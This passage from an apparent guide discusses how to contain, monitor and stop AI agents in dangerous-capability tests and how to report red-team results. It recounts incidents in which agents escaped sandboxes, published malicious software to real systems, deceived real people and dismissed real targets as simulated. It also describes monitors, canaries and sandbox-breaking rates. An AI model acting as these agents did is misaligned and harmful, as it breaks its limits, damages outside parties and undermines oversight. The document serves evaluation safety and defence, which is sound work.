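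Instructions should still be accurate. If testers tell a model that it has no internet access, it has good reason to treat every website it reaches as part of the exercise. In the run that ended with malicious software on 15 real systems, Mythos 5 first noted that publishing to the live registry would be wrong, but then convinced itself that everything was simulated, partly because the system date was in 2026.

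### Deciding what the agent may reach

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and AISI resumed most of its evaluations that week. AISI describes these changes as the first phase, with more to do.

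AISI also said that someone must now justify internet access for an evaluation, where previously it had been the default. A planner can apply the same rule to each connection by asking what would fail without it. The Australian guidance recommends threat modelling, which here means working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. For a cyber range, the result might look like this:

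| What the agent needs | Broad permission | Narrower substitute | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software packages | Open internet | A local copy that the agent can read but not change | New releases, and anything missing from the copy |
| Technical documentation | Live web search | Saved pages with a search tool | Recent pages |
| A place to share code | An account on a real site | A private site inside the environment | Real users and their reactions |
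| People to email | A working mail account | A dummy server with simulated recipients | Real human judgment |

Where a live connection is unavoidable, the permission should specify what the agent can do on a site as well as the site's address. On GitHub, for example, an agent can download tools, but it can also publish code and argue with other users. The permission could allow it to download files but not to upload them, open accounts or send messages.

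In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in AI training and testing. The agencies recommend keeping a strict list of approved addresses and routing all traffic through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Connections that exist only for the testers' convenience can also weaken containment. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reduced its models' routes to the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack those services and found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and now trains its most advanced models without internet access. Even so, METR and Redwood Research, another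 AI safety organisation, later found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

A planner should therefore expect a sandbox to have flaws that nobody has found yet, and put a second barrier behind it. Testers can look for flaws by having people or AI agents attack the sandbox before the real test. The US agencies advise using AI for this only where an agent that acts outside its limits couldn't harm critical systems.

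#### Names, credentials and separate runs

Both AISI's range and Irregular's scenario contained names that matched something real. Some domain names are permanently reserved for testing, but they make it obvious to the model that the company is fictional. The evaluator can instead register every domain in the scenario, so that an agent that gets out reaches a site the evaluator owns.

The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that the testers can quickly revoke. Each login should work only inside the test environment and expire when the run ends, so that a leaked copy is of little use. This wouldn't have prevented the token from being shared in AISI's incident, because the token apparently belonged to an account that the agent had set up itself. To prevent that, AISI would have had to stop the agents from opening accounts.

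The US agencies also suggest single-use infrastructure where possible, so that one agent can't leave anything behind for the next. AISI's agents ran in sandboxes but could still cooperate, because they all had access to GitHub. Before running several agents at once, testers should check whether the agents can write to any shared location, including logs and package stores.

#### Checking that the task has a solution

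AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that agents can solve them in the intended way. The simplest check is for a person to solve the task in the finished environment, using only the prompt, tools and connections that the agent will have. If the intended solution needs a package missing from the local copy, the person will discover this before an agent spends 15 hours looking for another way.

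A script can rerun the solution before each batch of runs to catch mistakes introduced later, but someone still has to read the prompt, because the script will succeed even if the agent is told that no solution exists. The prompt should also let the agent stop and report that it is stuck. This probably won't restrain a very persistent model, but it takes almost no effort to add and gives a less persistent one an acceptable way to fail.

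AISI had some warning that agents would look for shortcuts. On 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Testers who see agents cheating inside an environment should assume that some will also look for a solution outside it.

### Watching and stopping a run

Monitoring has to distinguish forbidden attacks from the attacks the agent is supposed to carry out. AISI is building a system in which a second model reviews each action before it takes effect, but acknowledges that this is difficult for cyber tests because permitted and forbidden actions look much alike.

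The destination of an agent's action is often a better sign of trouble than the action itself. An attempt to break into a machine inside the range is expected, while any attempt to contact an unapproved address is suspicious, even if the message looks harmless. Testers can also plant canaries, such as a fake password file in a place the agent has no reason to visit, and raise an alarm if anything touches them. They can leave a classifier in observation mode instead of switching it off. Its alerts help the people watching without reducing the agent's measured ability, though in a cyber test most alerts will probably be about permitted attacks.

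OpenAI tested an upgraded monitoring system on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the point at which they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what the system had to detect, so the test is fairly weak evidence of how well it would detect the next incident.

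The September incident is better evidence. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an agent can do a lot in 18 minutes, so alerts are good enough only for actions that testers can undo. The system should block actions like publishing software until someone approves them.

The people on duty also need to know how to stop a run. The Australian guidance tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure that operators can isolate systems when necessary. A useful rehearsal might go like this:

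1. Start a harmless agent that works on several machines and uses several logins.
2. At a time the duty staff don't expect, trigger an alert.
3. Measure how long they take to cut the network connections, stop the agent and revoke its logins.
4. Check that nothing is still running and that the old logins no longer work.
5. Confirm that the logs have survived and that the staff can say what the agent reached.

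The third step begins with cutting the connections because this stops further harm to outsiders and leaves the machines intact for investigators. Staff who wipe the machines first may destroy the only record of who was affected.

The US agencies want operators to have a policy for shutting agents down if monitoring goes offline or is tampered with. Before restarting, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism all work, and senior leaders should accept the risk. The written stop conditions in the rules of engagement should also cover monitoring failures and tampering.

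### Telling the people affected

Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has already put on the internet. In a separate run of AISI's test, a Mythos 5 agent placed a malicious installer in 145 GitHub repositories, and the installer ran in at least 53 of GitHub's automated containers. AISI told GitHub about the activity before publishing its report, and the two organisations worked together after the run to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted.

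Organisations can't be relied on to notice intrusions themselves. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusion. After reviewing its models' activity, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It's best to decide before the test who will contact outsiders and what the logs must contain. At a minimum, the first message should give the time of the activity, the addresses it came from, what the agent did or tried to do, and someone to call.

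Governments may soon set the deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government health website, and the government called the company's disclosure inadequate. It now plans to make frontier AI companies report incidents to it rapidly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announcement included no draft legislation, start date or definition of the companies covered.

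The US practices are voluntary, but their definition of what to report is workable. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break its operator's stated or implied limits. AISI never told its agents not to deceive strangers, but its incident would clearly count because the definition includes implied limits. The agencies also ask for reports of near misses, which may be the only incidents in a contained test.

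### What a test loses without the internet

Real attackers have internet access, so a test run without it can underestimate what a model would do for them. An agent that can't look up a newly published vulnerability may fail where the same agent with a search engine would succeed. The underestimate is probably small for tasks that depend mainly on reasoning about code the agent already has, and larger for tasks that require recent information or specialised tools.

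Success in a sealed environment is still solid evidence of ability, and internet access would rarely weaken that evidence, so it makes sense to run the sealed test first. If the model crosses the danger threshold, it doesn't need to be tested with internet access. Internet access is worth considering only when the sealed score is low and a higher score would change the decision.

Even then, testers can first estimate how much the lack of live internet access matters by comparing an agent's results with and without a library of saved pages. If the agent completes 30 percent of tasks with no reference material and 45 percent with the library, outside information clearly helps, and the live internet might help more. If the library makes no difference, the live internet may add little too, provided the library contains what an attacker would look for.

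A person could also fetch files at the agent's request. If an agent makes 40 requests per run and each takes three minutes to check, a person would spend two hours on each run, or 244 hours on 122 runs. This may be practical for a few final runs. Waiting for a person also slows the agent down, so its completion times wouldn't be comparable with those from other tests.

One objection is that AISI learned something important because its test was open. It saw an agent try to deceive real people, which it had never seen before and couldn't have seen in a sealed test with no people in it. But the student and the maintainer hadn't agreed to take part, and the outcome depended on how careful they were. A developer can study the same behaviour with simulated people, or with volunteers who have agreed that someone may try to deceive them at some point.

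### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September, took the first of these approaches. Language models played the entire environment, and the classifiers were off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the environment was simulated, AISI could let these attacks finish and count them, whereas in an open environment it would have had to stop them as soon as it noticed them.

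The precision of the comparison depends on the number of runs. If AISI had run each model 48 times, a hypothetical number that fits both percentages, Astra would have completed 14 attacks and Sol 3. The 95 percent ranges would be about 18 to 43 percent for Astra and 2 to 17 percent for Sol. Astra would still very likely complete attacks more often than Sol, but the true ratio of their rates could be much smaller or larger than the measured 4.6.

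A simulation is good for comparisons because testers can repeat it and change one thing at a time. For example, they could give half the agents a solvable task and half an impossible one, which would test AISI's idea that impossible tasks encourage agents to break rules.

It is much less clear how often the attacks would succeed outside the simulation. Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on how the simulated people and services respond. In July, a suspicious student and a careful maintainer stopped the real attack. A language model playing the maintainer might approve the code too easily, which would raise the completion rate, or be far more suspicious than a busy volunteer. The share of runs in which the agent starts an attack depends less on these responses, so testers should report it separately.

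The agent may also realise that the environment is simulated. In an experiment AISI described in April, an agent inside one of its sandboxes worked out the organisation's name and the identity of one of the human operators, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. If Astra is better than Sol at recognising a simulation, that could explain part of the gap between them.

Mythos 5 kept treating its targets as simulated after AISI had told it they were real, so an agent's remark that nothing around it is real could be either a sincere mistake or an excuse to carry on. Reading the agent's reasoning may not settle which it is.

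## Comparing the results and reporting them

Results from an unmitigated model and a protected system can be compared only if the tasks, effort and scoring were the same for both. Suppose a red team writes 200 harmful tasks and spends an hour trying each one on each of three targets. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Target | Tasks completed | Share of 200 | Reduction from the row above |
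|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated model | 120 | 60% | – |
| Refusal-trained model, no classifiers | 30 | 15% | 75% |
| Full system, with classifiers | 6 | 3% | 80% |

The reductions come from dividing each count by the one before it:

refusal training: 1 − 30/120 = 75%

classifiers: 1 − 6/30 = 80%

both together: 1 − 6/120 = 95%

A quarter of the original 120 tasks remain after the refusals, and a fifth of those remain after the classifiers, which leaves 0.25 × 0.20 = 5 percent of the original set. The combined reduction is therefore 95 percent, which is not the sum of the two reductions because the classifiers are only applied to what the refusals let through.

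Six successes is a small number to base a conclusion on. For a measured share p out of n tasks, the Wilson formula gives a 95 percent interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.03 and n = 200, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.4 percent. If we treat the three runs as separate samples, the overall reduction could be from 89 to 98 percent, and the reduction from the classifiers, estimated at 80 percent, could be from 53 to 91 percent.

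### Which layer gets the credit

The table shows that the refusals stopped 90 of 120 tasks and the classifiers stopped 24 of the remaining 30. The number of tasks each safeguard stops depends partly on the order in which the team added them, so the higher count for the refusals doesn't show that they are more effective.

It would help to test a fourth target, the unmitigated model with the classifiers switched on. If it completed 24 tasks, the classifiers would remove 80 percent with or without the refusals, and the order in which the safeguards were added wouldn't matter. If it completed only 10, the classifiers alone would remove 92 percent, and adding the refusals would take the count from 10 to 6, a reduction of 40 percent. The refusals would then remove 75 percent of completed tasks when the classifiers are off but only 40 percent when they are on. That gap would mean that the two safeguards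 stop many of the same tasks.

For most decisions, it's more useful to ask what happens if one layer fails. In this version of the example, losing the classifiers would raise the count from 6 to 30, while losing the refusals would raise it only to 10. The company should worry more about a classifier outage, even though the refusals seemed more important in the table.

The 75 percent figure is also accurate only if the unmitigated model is as capable as the released one. If removing the refusals had damaged the model, and an undamaged version would have completed 140 tasks, the refusals would be stopping 79 percent of those tasks.

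### How the reading can change

Suppose the logs show that the "unmitigated" model refused 40 of the 200 tasks. It completed 120 of the other 160, so without refusals it would have completed between 60 percent of all the tasks (if it failed all 40) and 80 percent (if it completed all 40). At 80 percent, the full system's reduction would be 1 − 6/160, or about 96 percent, which would make the safeguards look slightly better and the model considerably more dangerous.

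The count also treats every completed task as equally useful, but an attack may make the model's answers worse. Suppose graders score the unmitigated model's answers as 1, the 30 completions average 0.6, and the last 6 average 0.5. The weighted totals are then 120, 18 and 3, and the overall reduction is 97.5 percent. However, an average of 0.5 could mean that three answers were perfect and three were worthless, and the average doesn't matter if one good answer is enough to cause the harm.

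If the team tested the full system on staging, and staging ran a stricter classifier than production, the count of 6 gives only a rough range for the live service. If the classifier is the only difference, the production count should be between 6 (if the looser classifier catches just as much) and 30 (if it catches nothing), or 3 to 15 percent. Narrowing that range requires a test with the production settings.

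The rate per attempt is the wrong figure if attackers can retry. With a 3 percent chance each time, 20 independent tries would give about a 46 percent chance of at least one success. But we can't tell from a single pass through the tasks whether retrying helps. It may be that 6 of the tasks succeed every time and the other 194 never do, in which case retrying makes no difference. Running each task five times would help distinguish these cases. The report could then give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of tasks that succeeded at least once.

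These rates depend on which tasks the red team chose, so they are not probabilities of harm. If the team added 100 tasks that the full system always blocks, the success rate would fall from 3 to 2 percent, but no one would be safer. The rates also leave out other inputs to a risk estimate, such as how many people would try.

### What a report must state

Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting red team exercises, so they drew up questions for future exercises, including which model version was tested, what guardrails were already in place, what resources were used, and why any details were withheld. This table adapts the idea to the invented exercise, assuming that all the complications above applied.

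| What to state | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Target and version | Release candidate of 2 November; the unmitigated version has the same weights, with further training to remove refusals |
| Safeguards on and off | Listed by name for each of the three targets |
| Environment | Staging, with a stricter classifier than production |
| Tester knowledge | Testers had read the design and saw every classifier decision |
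| Effort | One hour per task on each target, 600 hours in all; one attempt per task |
| Refusals | The unmitigated model refused 40 of 200 tasks |
| Scoring | 120, 30 and 6 completions; 120, 18 and 3 after grading for usefulness |
| Uncertainty | 3 percent for the full system, with a 95 percent interval of 1.4 to 6.4 |
| Untested paths | Stolen accounts, planted instructions, languages other than English |
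| Fixes and retests | Two weaknesses patched; the old attacks now fail; no new campaign yet |
| When the result lapses | On any change to the model, system prompt, classifiers or tools, and after six months in any case |

The last row has a time limit as well as a list of changes because outsiders keep finding new attacks even when the developer changes nothing.

Naming the exact version tested matters even when the testers are independent and competent. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi notes that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's November 2026 model that was stronger at AI research than the released version. Without that detail, readers would assume METR's results applied to the released model and overestimate its AI research ability.

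Untested paths are harder to report, partly because testers may not notice what they skipped. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with limited time sometimes kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Giving only the total number of attempts would hide this, so a report should break the total down by type of harm.

### A badly worded conclusion

A press release about the invented exercise might read: "Red teaming found that our assistant blocks 97 percent of attacks and is safe to release."

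The 97 percent counts every task that failed, including 80 that the unmitigated model didn't complete either, so it isn't the share that the safeguards blocked. The sentence also applies a result from staging to the product. The exercise couldn't have shown that the assistant is safe to release, because that depends on how much harm the company is willing to accept.

A better version would be: "Informed testers spent an hour on each of 200 harmful tasks on a staging copy of the assistant and completed 6 (3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 1.4 to 6.4). They completed 120 of the tasks on the same model with no classifiers and most of its refusals removed. Production uses a less strict classifier, so more attacks may succeed there. We did not test repeated attempts or stolen accounts."

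This version is longer and less reassuring. A press office will probably want to cut the last two sentences, even though they are the most likely to change a reader's mind.

### What companies disclosed in 2025

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues surveyed what AI companies had published about their models' dangerous capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI came out best because its report on o1 gave detailed results for chemical, biological and similar threats both before and after safeguards. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but didn't define the term or publish results for the protected models. Google tested only the protected version of Gemini 1.5 and said that refusals had become more frequent, without saying how frequent. At the time, Google's cloud customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked, so readers also needed results for the unprotected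 model to judge what it could do if someone removed the refusals.

Meta reported its chemical and biological weapons testing of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence that didn't make clear which version it had tested. Alibaba published a brief check of refusals, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for its V3 model. Outside evaluators didn't supply the missing information, since they mostly had access only to models with safeguards.

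OpenAI had the best record but didn't keep it up for its next major product. By July, when Bowen and colleagues updated the survey, the company had released its research tool Deep Research without a comparable report on o3, the model behind it.

The survey didn't examine in detail how hard each company had tried to draw out its models' abilities, which determines how informative an unmitigated model's score is. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight companies' disclosures on this point with the EU's standard. It notes that Anthropic reported using flexible token limits in cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and allowing five attempts in some chemical and biological tests.

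All of this describes the past. The finding about Google concerns a model that Google replaced long ago, so it would be unfair to quote it as describing Google's current reports.

### What newer reports contain

Companies now publish more results of both kinds, but often from different tests:

| Model | Safeguards off or reduced | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Biological and cyber capability, in the less restricted Mythos | No critical-severity jailbreak found in Fable; fewer wrongful blocks than Fable 5 had at launch |
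| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Agent tests without the production safeguards; a simulated influence campaign run by a helpful-only version | Cyber safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's; no critical-severity jailbreak found |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Mythos rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities | About 55 percent fewer blocks in Fable than in Fable 5.1 |
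| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 83.0 percent of cyber tasks solved by the jailbroken model with blocking off | 10.0 percent with blocking on, and none after fixes |

OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 comes closest to the worked example, because it used the same attack on the same tasks and changed only the blocking. The safeguards reduced what the attack achieved by 88 percent (1 − 10.0/83.0). OpenAI's jailbreak tests and AISI's supply-chain simulations can't be used for the same calculation for GPT-6 Astra, because neither covered the full system.

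A careless reader could easily confuse results for the Opus 5.5 model with results for the production system. In tests without the production safeguards, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated, and helped with legitimate security work more often. These findings apply to the model alone, but customers use it with additional safeguards, which Anthropic describes as comparably robust to those on another of its products. That comparison is useful to readers who know how robust the other product is, but it doesn't give them a success rate.

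In its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sensibly uses Mythos to measure capability and Fable to assess the stricter safeguards. But Mythos has safeguards of its own, so it isn't quite an unmitigated model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newer pair.

The 55 percent drop in blocks comes from early testing in Anthropic's own apps, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop is not evidence for Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, though the claim may be true. Suppose that Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, 950 of them legitimate and 50 malicious, and Fable 5.2 blocked 450 from the same traffic. Those 450 could include all 50 malicious requests or none of them. To tell the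 difference, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks on both versions and publish both success rates.

Results also need safeguard labels when they are used to compare models. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 percent of the vulnerabilities "with safeguards disabled", but doesn't say whether safeguards were disabled for Mythos 5.2, which scored 89.6 percent. If Mythos kept some safeguards and they blocked part of the work, the gap in ability is wider than the reported 8.3 points.

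Comparisons over time can also be complicated by a change in how often models voice suspicion that they are being tested. In more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 3.1 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice this suspicion. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use, and a report that gave the 3.1 percent without mentioning the suspicion would be misleading.

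### What the EU Code requires

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice promises to send the AI Office a report on each new model that poses systemic risk. The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires this report to compare the risks when safeguards are in place to those "with the model fully elicited".

An earlier draft, which Bowen and colleagues quoted with approval, called for the risk "with and without" safeguards. The final wording is less direct, since a developer could conceivably do a lot of elicitation on a model that still refuses some requests. But the Code also instructs developers to give evaluation teams suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to check for refusals that artificially lower the scores. The natural reading is that the comparison needs an unmitigated model, or something very close to one.

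The developer has to compare risks, so reporting only the counts 120, 30 and 6 wouldn't be enough. The European Commission treats test results as one input to a risk estimate, alongside sources such as incident data and scenarios of how the harm might happen. The estimate must cover probability and severity, but the developer may express it in words instead of numbers. The Code requires developers to test their safeguards under attack, and to do so more thoroughly when the decision to release depends more on them. It doesn't require a separate figure for each layer.

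The report must also include:

- All evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with the methods, the scoring and the elicitation, and how scores compare across model versions and test settings.
- At least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
- The reasons why the developer considers the risk acceptable, including its safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

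The random samples are a good idea because they prevent a developer from submitting only its most flattering transcripts. Five is very few, though. If 3 percent of attempts succeeded, five random samples would have an 86 percent chance of containing no successes. The AI Office can ask for more, and developers must in any case include any transcript that materially affects how the risk should be understood.

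The developer must update the report if one of the stated conditions occurs or if the model's abilities change materially, for instance because it gets new tools or more computing power. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

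The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Developers need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results, so a developer could comply without publishing either side of the comparison.

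### Disclosure and the danger of a guide for attackers

A full report on a red team exercise would be useful to an attacker. The transcripts contain attacks that worked, the results for each layer show which layer to attack, and the list of untested paths shows where nobody has looked for weaknesses.

Most of what readers need is much less dangerous. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that 6 of 200 tasks succeeded or that testers spent an hour on each, but would gain a lot more from learning which six succeeded. The number of hours to the first success is a borderline case because a low figure might attract attackers, but it is also one of the best measures of how well the safeguards work. The developer should usually publish it after fixing the weakness.

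Publishing the attacks is sometimes worthwhile. Feffer and colleagues describe one exercise whose organisers released all 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models. Releasing attacks is easier to justify when they get offensive remarks out of a chatbot than when they get help with a weapon. Only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined led to any published examples of harmful behaviour.

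Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies at least say whether a model crossed a danger threshold, and give the detailed methods and results to a government body, which would write a public summary. This is a reasonable minimum, but readers also need to know where the threshold is. thezvi makes this complaint about the biological tests of Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold. thezvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it.

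If the comparison is required, a developer may have to build a helpful-only model that it wouldn't otherwise have made, and someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and think strict access controls can manage it. They are probably right about developers that already guard their weights well. A developer that can't keep a helpful-only model safe for a few weeks has a more serious problem than how it reports results, because a thief who stole the released model's weights could remove the refusals anyway.

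Developers also have an incentive to call embarrassing results dangerous. One way to limit this is to consider each removal separately. If a detail would help an attacker but wouldn't change a reader's conclusion, the developer can leave it out. If it would change the conclusion, the developer should publish it in a less specific form, such as "the classifiers added little protection in one of the languages we tested", and give the rest to the AI Office or AISI. The developer should also state in the public version that it removed something and who has seen the full text.
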